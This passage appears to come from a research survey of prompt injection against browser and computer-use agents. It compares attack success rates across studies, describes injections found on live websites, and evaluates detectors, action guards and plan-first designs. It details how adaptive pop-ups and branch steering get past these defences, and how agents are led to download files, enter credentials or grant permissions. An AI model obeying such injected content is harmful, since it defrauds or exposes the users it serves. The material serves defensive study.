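Opus 4.5 appears in enough studies to show how much a rate depends on the test:

| Test of Opus 4.5 | What the attacker had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test, newer safeguards | An automated attacker; rate per attack encountered | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | The same | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | One attempt | 4.7% |
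| Gray Swan's benchmark | 100 attempts | 63% |
| Ding and colleagues' pop-up tasks | Pop-ups written to suit each task; success in any of three runs | 44% |
| Liao and colleagues' desktop tests | The 50 cases that had worked best on earlier agents | 83% |

The Opus 4.5 weights were presumably the same in all six rows, so the model alone can't explain the spread. The academic researchers chose or tailored attacks to suit the task and left out the safeguards Anthropic built for its browser extension. Their measures of success differed too.

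Attack success rates differ even more between commercial agents and the small open models used in image studies. Many of those studies report rates above 90%. The models probably had little training against injection, the test agents had few or no added safeguards, and the attackers could use the model's weights to compute an attack image. Any one of these conditions could produce a high rate.

Gray Swan's results suggest that training matters a great deal. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests, so contestants presumably wrote most of them without access to gradients. If so, public weights don't explain why open models failed far more often than Gemini. Another test, run without safeguards, also suggests that the model itself matters, since the attack success rate fell from about 80% for Opus 4.6 to under 1% for Mythos Preview.

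But for Opus 4.6, safeguards made nearly as much difference as a better model did. Anyone who builds an agent on an open model has to supply their own safeguards, and Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter argues that companies doing this need a model that behaves well by default.

None of these comparisons shows how much protection comes from keeping the weights secret. Measuring that would require computing adversarial images directly on a current commercial model and testing them with and without safeguards, which only the developer or an outsider given special access could do. Low attack success rates for readable instructions may not carry over to optimised images, because a model trained to distrust suspicious text may not have learned to ignore altered pixels.

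### Injections on live websites

To see what injections agents might encounter outside such tests, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* explains that the search covered static websites such as blogs, forums and comment sections. Google left social media for a separate study, although strangers' posts are one of the easiest ways for attackers to reach an agent.

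Many of the apparent attacks were harmless. Research papers and security blogs quote injections to explain them, and a scanner can't easily tell these quotations from real attacks. An agent may have the same difficulty. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report on injections found on real websites, includes a warning to AI systems not to follow the commands it quotes.

Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's findings that most of the injections came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and that they did not use the more advanced methods researchers had published. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete every file on the user's machine, but Google thought such a simple attack was unlikely to work.

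Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is a relative increase, so malicious injections could still be a tiny share of the archive.

Other security companies have found attacks with clearer criminal aims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten that the firm Forcepoint found, whose goals include committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, the codes that give software access to online services. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani points out that the danger depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and an agent that can only summarise pages is low-risk.

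Zscaler, another security company, documented two organised campaigns. In one, the attackers disguised a payment scam as software documentation, and in the other they impersonated a cryptocurrency service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the pages, then used the pages' styling code to hide the instructions from people. An agent that works only from screenshots would not normally receive text hidden this way.

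Unit 42 reports its first observed case of a website using an injection to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. An advertising network's review is one of the barriers between an attacker and a user's screen. If an AI does the reviewing, an attacker may be able to use injection twice, first to get the advertisement accepted and then to steer the agentic browser that sees it.

None of these findings shows how many victims there have been. An archive of web pages records the instructions on a page but not what an agent did after reading them. Successful attacks may also be the hardest to find. When Zenity's researchers stole emails through Claude in Chrome, the user still received the summary they asked for, so a real victim would have had little reason to report anything.

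## Tests of defences

Researchers have tested defences at several points in the agent loop. Some defences add a warning or a few worked examples to the model's text input. Others inspect the page before the agent acts on it, or check each proposed action before the computer executes it. Developers can also build limits into the surrounding software so that the agent can't take certain actions, whatever the model outputs.

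Several of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Utah tested many of the same defences against pop-ups that looked harmless and hid where their buttons led. Most of the defences made little or no difference, and those that helped usually did much worse once the attacker adapted to them.

### Warnings and worked examples

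The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the agent to ignore pop-ups. In the 2024 pop-up study, a short warning had almost no effect. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, similarly found that a warning reduced successful pop-up attacks on GPT-4o by only 7.6%. Warnings worked better against advertisements that merely distract the agent, reducing failures by up to 63.2%. But attacks that hid form fields in a page's code succeeded more often when the agent was warned.

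One defence puts worked examples in the agent's conversation history before the task begins. Each example contains a screenshot, a user's request and a good response, which first lists anything risky or distracting on the screen and then plans an action that avoids it. Some examples show a clean page and a response that finds nothing unusual, so that the agent doesn't treat everything as suspicious.

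With these examples, the success rate of pop-up attacks fell from 58.3% to 5.1%, a relative reduction of 91.2%. Attacks through hidden form fields succeeded 74.6% less often on average, and the distracting advertisements stopped working altogether. On pages without pop-ups, the agent completed 45.8% of tasks, up from 40.3%. The defence worked best when the risk analysis came before the plan.

Yang and colleagues wrote three examples for each kind of attack and tested the agent on the same kinds. They found that fewer than three were enough for a given attack, so a developer can add examples for a new attack with little work. But someone has to notice the new attack first, and the tests provide little evidence about attacks that the examples don't cover.

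### Detectors that inspect the page

A detector is a separate program that examines each page and flags any injection it finds. For *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small vision-language models to do this, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. WARD receives the user's request, the screenshot and the page's HTML. It runs alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

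The training had three stages:

1. The models trained on about 177,000 examples from real websites and imitation platforms. Roughly half contained an injection. Many of the others contained harmless pop-ups, banners and messages, because earlier detectors had often mistaken ordinary instructions for attacks.
2. The researchers added attacks on the detector itself, such as text asking it to ignore suspicious content.
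3. An attacking model rewrote injections until some got past the detector, and the researchers retrained the detector on those.

Without the second stage, the larger model caught as few as 17.3% of the VPI-Bench attacks when they also carried text aimed at the detector, while the finished versions caught all of them.

WARD also caught every attack in WASP and the 2024 pop-up tests, and it raised false alarms at about 0.25% of steps in ordinary web tasks. When an attacker could try ten versions of each injection, at most 5.6% of the test cases got past it. However, in the third stage, a checking model discarded any rewritten attack that was not recognisably malicious. WARD was therefore probably trained on few attacks whose text looks innocent until the agent clicks.

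Other detectors do much less computation. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, look for signs of an attack in the screenshot without using a large model to interpret the page. One sign is unusual smoothness. For a screenshot *x*, the detector calculates

φ(x) = mean(‖∇x‖²) − [mean(‖∇x‖)]²

Here ‖∇x‖ is how sharply the brightness changes at a pixel, the means cover the whole image, and φ is the variance of these changes. A page with text, photographs and empty space has a high φ, while a visually uniform page has a low one. SnapGuard raises an alarm when φ falls below a threshold, which the developer sets so that only a chosen share of ordinary pages trigger it.

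SnapGuard also inverts the near-white parts of the screenshot, which makes faint text easier to read, and searches the text for phrases that urge an action. It takes 1.81 seconds per page, compared with 14.50 seconds for a version that uses GPT-4o. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of correct alarms, was 0.75, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.71. If the two shares were equal, SnapGuard would miss a quarter of attacks and a quarter of its alarms would be false.

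Detectors may also miss optimised images. Zhang and colleagues cite WAInjectBench, an earlier comparison in which some detectors recognised explicit instructions and visible changes to images. The detectors largely missed changes too small to see and attacks without explicit instructions.

### Guards that check each action

A guard judges what the agent is about to do, which could help against unfamiliar attacks because deleting a user's files is suspicious however the request is worded. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard called DeAction, which intercepts each action before the computer executes it. An action passes, even if it is slow or clumsy, as long as it serves the user's own instruction, does no unauthorised harm, and could reasonably help complete the task.

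DeAction first uses a language model to judge quickly whether an action is an obvious part of the task, such as opening the email program to send an email. If it is, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model examines the screen for injected instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. If DeAction rejects the action, it sends its reasons to the agent, which can propose another action up to three times.

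Ning and colleagues tested the DeAction guard on high-risk RedTeamCUA cases. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time without the guard and 6% with it. The rate fell from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent and from 32% to 2% for OpenCUA-72B, an open model. A warning in the system prompt lowered the rate for OpenCUA-72B only to 24%.

The DeAction guard did little harm to ordinary work. On OSWorld, Sonnet 4.5 completed 40.7% of tasks with DeAction and 42.9% without it, while the other two agents did slightly better with it. Under attack, Sonnet 4.5 completed 76% of the user's tasks with DeAction, compared with 44% without it, because the guard helped it return to the task instead of just stopping. The checks took about 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step.

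On 2,264 hand-labelled actions, the best version of DeAction caught 76.8% of those that departed from the user's task. Well-disguised instructions could get past both its quick judgement and its longer analysis. The attacks in these tests weren't designed to evade DeAction, so their low success rates don't show how it would perform against attacks that were.

### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

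AdaptiveVPI, the University of Utah benchmark that includes the television example, tests defences against both disguised and adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier pop-ups often state the harmful request openly. A detector can catch an advertisement that tells the agent to upload a file of bank details because the text is suspicious, but the text of a notice asking the user to sign in again looks ordinary even if its button leads to a malicious site.

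The researchers made imitations of ten websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, the BBC and Walmart, and gave the agent one ordinary task on each. They wrote six pop-ups: two security checks, two sign-in requests, one offer of notifications and one offer of a browser extension. Each pop-up's button could start a file download, open a fake sign-in form or open a permission request page. The combinations gave 180 pages for the screenshot-only agent and another 180 for the browser-use agent. Each agent visited each of its pages three times.

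The benchmark records three levels of success for the attacker:

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicks, types or otherwise interacts with that page.
- Compromise means that it requests the attacker's file, types something into the fake sign-in form, or submits the permission form.

Downloads start with the first click and involve no second page, so they count only towards compromise. Compromise can therefore be more common than engagement.

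Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without a defence, the screenshot-only agent had a diversion rate of 93.3%, an engagement rate of 93.3% and a compromise rate of 92.0%. For the browser-use agent, the rates were 100%, 84.7% and 89.3%. Even with no defence, the browser-use agent did not interact with the attacker's page in about 15% of its visits. Counting every failed attack as a success for the defence would therefore have overstated the protection.

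The table shows the compromise rate with each defence, first on the original pages and then after the attacker adapted the pages to that defence.

| Defence | Screenshot-only agent | Browser-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 96.5% → 99.1% | 89.4% → 96.7% |
| Warning from the 2024 pop-up study | 98.7% → 99.3% | 91.9% → 94.8% |
| Warning from WASP | 97.2% → 98.7% | 93.7% → 97.4% |
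| In-Context Defense (worked examples) | 36.9% → 69.8% | 90.9% → 95.2% |
| WARD, 0.8 billion parameters | 92.0% → 96.3% | 88.7% → 95.4% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 91.5% → 96.1% | 87.0% → 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% → 78.3% | 15.9% → 80.6% |
| Image classifier from WAInjectBench | 92.0% → 96.9% | 89.3% → 95.6% |
| LLaVA model asked to detect injections | 92.0% → 95.9% | 89.3% → 95.9% |
| Text classifier from WAInjectBench | Not applicable | 89.3% → 94.3% |
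| DeAction | 60.9% → 88.3% | 70.4% → 74.1% |
| Average | 78.2% → 91.87% | 81.4% → 91.99% |

The disguise caused most of the damage. Before any adaptation, seven of the ten defences either lowered the screenshot-only agent's compromise rate by at most one percentage point or raised it. WARD stopped almost no attacks, although it had caught all of them in its designers' versions of the earlier tests.

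To check that the disguise was responsible, Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent and defences on VPI-Bench's explicit pop-ups. Without a defence, the browser-use agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 98.8% of runs and met the compromise criterion in 35.1%. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced both figures to zero. On pages that offered the screenshot-only agent a file, the compromise rate was 82.7% without a defence, zero with WARD, 17.3% with SnapGuard and 32.7% with DeAction. The warnings and the WAInjectBench classifiers had little effect on either benchmark.

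### Why three defences helped, and what adaptation changed

SnapGuard gave the best protection on the original pages, but nearly all its alarms came from its smoothness check, which is unrelated to the deception. The browser-use agent's screenshots had plain borders, which pushed most attack pages below the check's threshold. The screenshot-only agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the relevant runs but never interacted with it, because those pages were bare enough to set off the alarm. An attacker can change how plain a page looks without changing the request it contains.

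DeAction mainly flagged the notification and browser-extension pop-ups, which were unrelated to the user's task. It had less reason to flag the sign-in notices. The worked examples also led the screenshot-only agent to dismiss notification and extension pop-ups, but they did not protect the browser-use agent.

In the adaptive tests, a language model received a description of the defence. For up to ten rounds, it revised the pop-up's wording and the pages' appearance, using the defence's responses to earlier versions. It could not change the pop-up's theme, the user's task or the button's destination. Three new runs then tested the defence on each resulting page.

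Adaptation had the greatest effect on SnapGuard (see table) and removed most of DeAction's benefit for the screenshot-only agent. Part of the increase in compromise rates probably came from more persuasive pages rather than better evasion. The two WAInjectBench detectors used with the screenshot-only agent had raised no alarms on the original pages, so evasion could not improve, yet the compromise rate still rose from 92.0% to about 96%.

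Defences still gave some protection against the harms they were suited to. After adapting, attackers got the browser-use agent to grant permission in only 43.3% of runs with DeAction, which often rejected that step as unrelated to the task. With the worked examples, the screenshot-only agent typed into the fake sign-in form in 46.7% of runs. One example showed an agent refusing to enter a password, so this defence worked best against the harm it illustrated.

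The DeAction result may be too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues ran the guard on Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas its designers used GPT-5.1 in their live tests and found that a weaker model was noticeably worse at the longer analysis. Zhang and colleagues also applied the guard to recordings of undefended runs and stopped at the first action the guard flagged, so the agent could not correct itself.

The overall rates also do not predict how often these pages would succeed against a current commercial agent. An 8-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the models in the best-known agentic browsers, and developers report much lower rates for their own agents. The benchmark counts any text typed into a fake sign-in form as a successful attack, even if it is not a real password, and any request for a file, even if no one opens it. A real attacker, however, could make more than ten attempts.

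### The same pages on other models

Zhang and colleagues also took the pages that had compromised the Qwen agents in at least two of three runs and showed them to agents running on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. They made no further changes to the pages and kept the same defences.

| Model | Screenshot-only agent | Browser-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, used to develop the pages | 98.3% | 96.6% |
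| Gemma-4-12B | 92.2% | 84.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 83.9% | 94.7% |

These compromise rates, averaged across the defences, are far above the transfer rates for MIRAGE's optimised images, probably because all three models can understand a sign-in notice. An attacker who can't query a company's agent could therefore practise on a free model.

The word "transfer" slightly overstates the result. The pages had already succeeded at least twice, and Gemma and Muse were usually about as vulnerable to them with no defence. The original pop-ups might also have worked well on both models. Muse's lower rate as a screenshot-only agent doesn't show that it was more careful, because many of its failures involved the browser-extension offer, where it usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button.

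### The cost of false alarms

Zhang and colleagues retrained the larger version of the WARD detector on the new attack, and the compromise rate fell to zero on both agents. They then replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices that looked similar. The retrained detector flagged 38.9% of these notices on the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% on the browser-use agent, whereas the original WARD had flagged 1.1% on each.

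Such rates are especially costly because most pop-ups are harmless. The chance that an alarm is correct is

P(attack | alarm) = d·b / [d·b + f·(1 − b)]

where *b* is the share of pop-ups that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious pop-ups the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless ones it flags.

The retrained detector flags 38.9% of harmless pop-ups on the screenshot-only agent. If one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious and the detector always caught it, a user would see about 389 false alarms for each true one, and only about 0.26% of alarms would be correct. On the browser-use agent, there would be about 766 false alarms for each true one. To have only one false alarm for each true one, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless pop-ups.

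No one has measured what share of web pop-ups target agents, so the figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. If malicious pop-ups were rarer, the ratio of false alarms to real attacks would be higher. The original WARD would produce only about 11 false alarms per 1,000 pop-ups, but it let nearly all of these attacks through.

The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the detector had trained on the benchmark's attack pages and the comparison uses the original attack, not one adapted to the new detector. The detector may have learned to flag a certain kind of pop-up without being able to tell a trick from a real notice. The false-alarm rate on VPI-Bench's harmless pop-ups suggests this, since it rose from zero to more than 40% on both agents.

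DeAction raised false alarms even without retraining. On clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner, it stopped the browser-use agent in 43 of 60 runs and the screenshot-only agent in five. None of the detectors raised false alarms on these pages. A false alarm matters less when the agent can try another action, as it could in Ning and colleagues' own tests. If every alarm interrupts the user instead, users may start approving requests without reading them.

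### Planning before the agent sees the screen

All these defences try to recognise an attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), adapts a design that prevents web content from giving the agent new instructions. The original CaMeL system protected agents that use software tools with clearly defined functions, such as sending an email to a named address.

The design uses two models. A planner receives the user's request but never the screen, and it writes a complete program before the agent does anything. A second model receives the screen but can only answer questions written into the program, such as where the search box is or whether a cookie banner is visible. Ordinary code runs the program and uses the answers to choose between branches the planner wrote. If a web page contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger, the agent won't send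 it unless the program already includes that step.

The researchers call this property control flow integrity. It holds however persuasive the page's text is, because that text never reaches the model that determines what the agent may do.

The planner must prepare for screens it cannot see. The browser may be open or closed, and a site may show a cookie banner or put its menu somewhere unexpected. The researchers therefore instruct the planner to have the program observe the screen and verify what is there before acting. An average program has 41 calls to tools or the second model and about 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in CaMeL's original text-only setting. Roughly half of the prepared steps go unused in any one run.

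Agents complete fewer tasks with this design. Foerster and colleagues tested it on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in at most 15 steps without the defence. With the defence, the model completed 28.4% of them on a single attempt and 56.9% in at least one of five attempts. The paper bases its claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance on the five-attempt figure.

The single-attempt result is more relevant to most users. A benchmark can try five programs and check automatically whether any succeeded, but in real use a failed program may already have sent the wrong email. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence. The researchers kept only tasks that Claude had already completed once, so the undefended agent would probably also fail some of them on a second attempt.

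The study also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.4% of OSWorld tasks without the defence and 29.0% with it, but the first figure comes from a single attempt and the second from the best of three. The defended agent completed about 22% on first attempts alone, if the 30 tasks that OSWorld cannot check are counted as successes in both cases. These figures therefore don't show that the design improves a small agent's performance, though it may reduce it only slightly.

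The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A related version, in which the planner writes one step at a time without seeing the screen's contents, used 29.6 times as many.

This approach doesn't work for requests whose necessary steps are written in the untrusted material. If a user asks an agent to follow an online installation guide, for example, the planner can't write the program without reading the guide, and reading it would defeat the protection. The RedTeamCUA tests included such requests.

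### Attacks that stay inside the plan

An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A web-browsing program will usually include a branch for closing cookie banners, so the researchers put a fake one inside an advertisement. The second model reported the fake banner's position, the program clicked it, and the browser opened the attacker's page.

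They also computed an adversarial image for an advertising banner using the weights of the second model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. When the program queried the model for a link to a database of natural products, the model returned the position of a particular drug instead, with a plausible reason, and the program clicked the wrong link. As in the shopping attacks, every action was of a kind the user had requested.

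The researchers tried two checks on the second model's answers. The first compared the answers with the page's code, and it stopped the false cookie banner in one advertising format but not in another. The second asked a different model to look for signs of an attack. That model struggled to distinguish false cookie banners from real ones without interrupting ordinary tasks, and it missed the adversarial image. The demonstrations show that branch steering is possible, but not how often it would succeed on real sites, where the attacker would also have to predict roughly what the program contains.

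No one has tested the AdaptiveVPI pop-ups against such an agent, but they would probably have mixed success. A program for finding the cheapest television does not need to install a browser extension. But a careful planner might include a branch for signing in if the session expires, and the false sign-in notice could trigger it. Adding such branches makes the agent more reliable but also gives an attacker more ways to manipulate it.

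### Fixed limits or trained resistance

Security researchers and developers disagree about how much to rely on the model's own judgement. Bargury complains that agentic browsers' "main mitigation is model safety training". His company, Zenity, prefers hard boundaries, which are limits enforced by ordinary code. Developers use some of these limits, but they also monitor the model's inputs and actions, train it to resist injections, and ask the user to confirm important steps.

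Zenity's strongest argument is that a fixed limit still works when the model is fooled. OpenAI's block on clicking Amazon's purchase button held, but the Atlas checks that relied on judgement failed. Bargury says some companies' limits "meaningfully made our lives as hackers difficult". AdaptiveVPI also supports his distrust of judgement, at least for a small model, because rewording a page often defeated defences that had looked reliable.

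But a limit protects only what it covers. Zenity eventually got around both the blocked purchase button and Perplexity's block on local files. Repairing a faulty block and testing the repair is a convincing answer for the file block. It is less convincing for the purchase, which Amazon's shopping assistant made instead, because a developer can't list every other program that might carry out a forbidden action.

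Fixed limits are also hard to write for an agent that clicks. A rule can stop an email tool from sending a confidential document to a stranger, because the tool's inputs specify the document and the recipient. But a click at a pair of coordinates could log in, delete a file or close an advertisement, and the command looks the same in each case. According to Foerster and colleagues, agentic browsers have an advantage because software can inspect the web requests that follow a click. Software often has no equivalent way to check a computer-use agent's clicks in desktop programs.

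Developers also have practical reasons to train the model. A trained model may recognise an attack that nobody wrote a rule for, and it can keep abilities that a fixed limit would remove. Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview suggest that better models can resist far more attacks even without added safeguards. Training is also better suited to attacks that only try to influence a choice, such as which product to buy, because a rule that permits shopping also permits buying the wrong product. Zenity replies that an attacker can practise until one page works reliably.

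User confirmation is hard to classify. Bargury counts human review as a hard boundary because code can force the agent to wait for an answer, but the protection then depends on the person paying attention, as it did in the Operator tests.

To defend against the fake sign-in notice, a browser could refuse to let the agent type a saved password on any site other than the one where the user saved it. Password managers already apply this rule when they fill in passwords. The rule would work however convincing the notice was, and it would cause few interruptions because most sign-ins happen on the expected site. It would not stop the same pop-up if the button downloaded a file, so the browser would need separate rules for downloads and for permissions.
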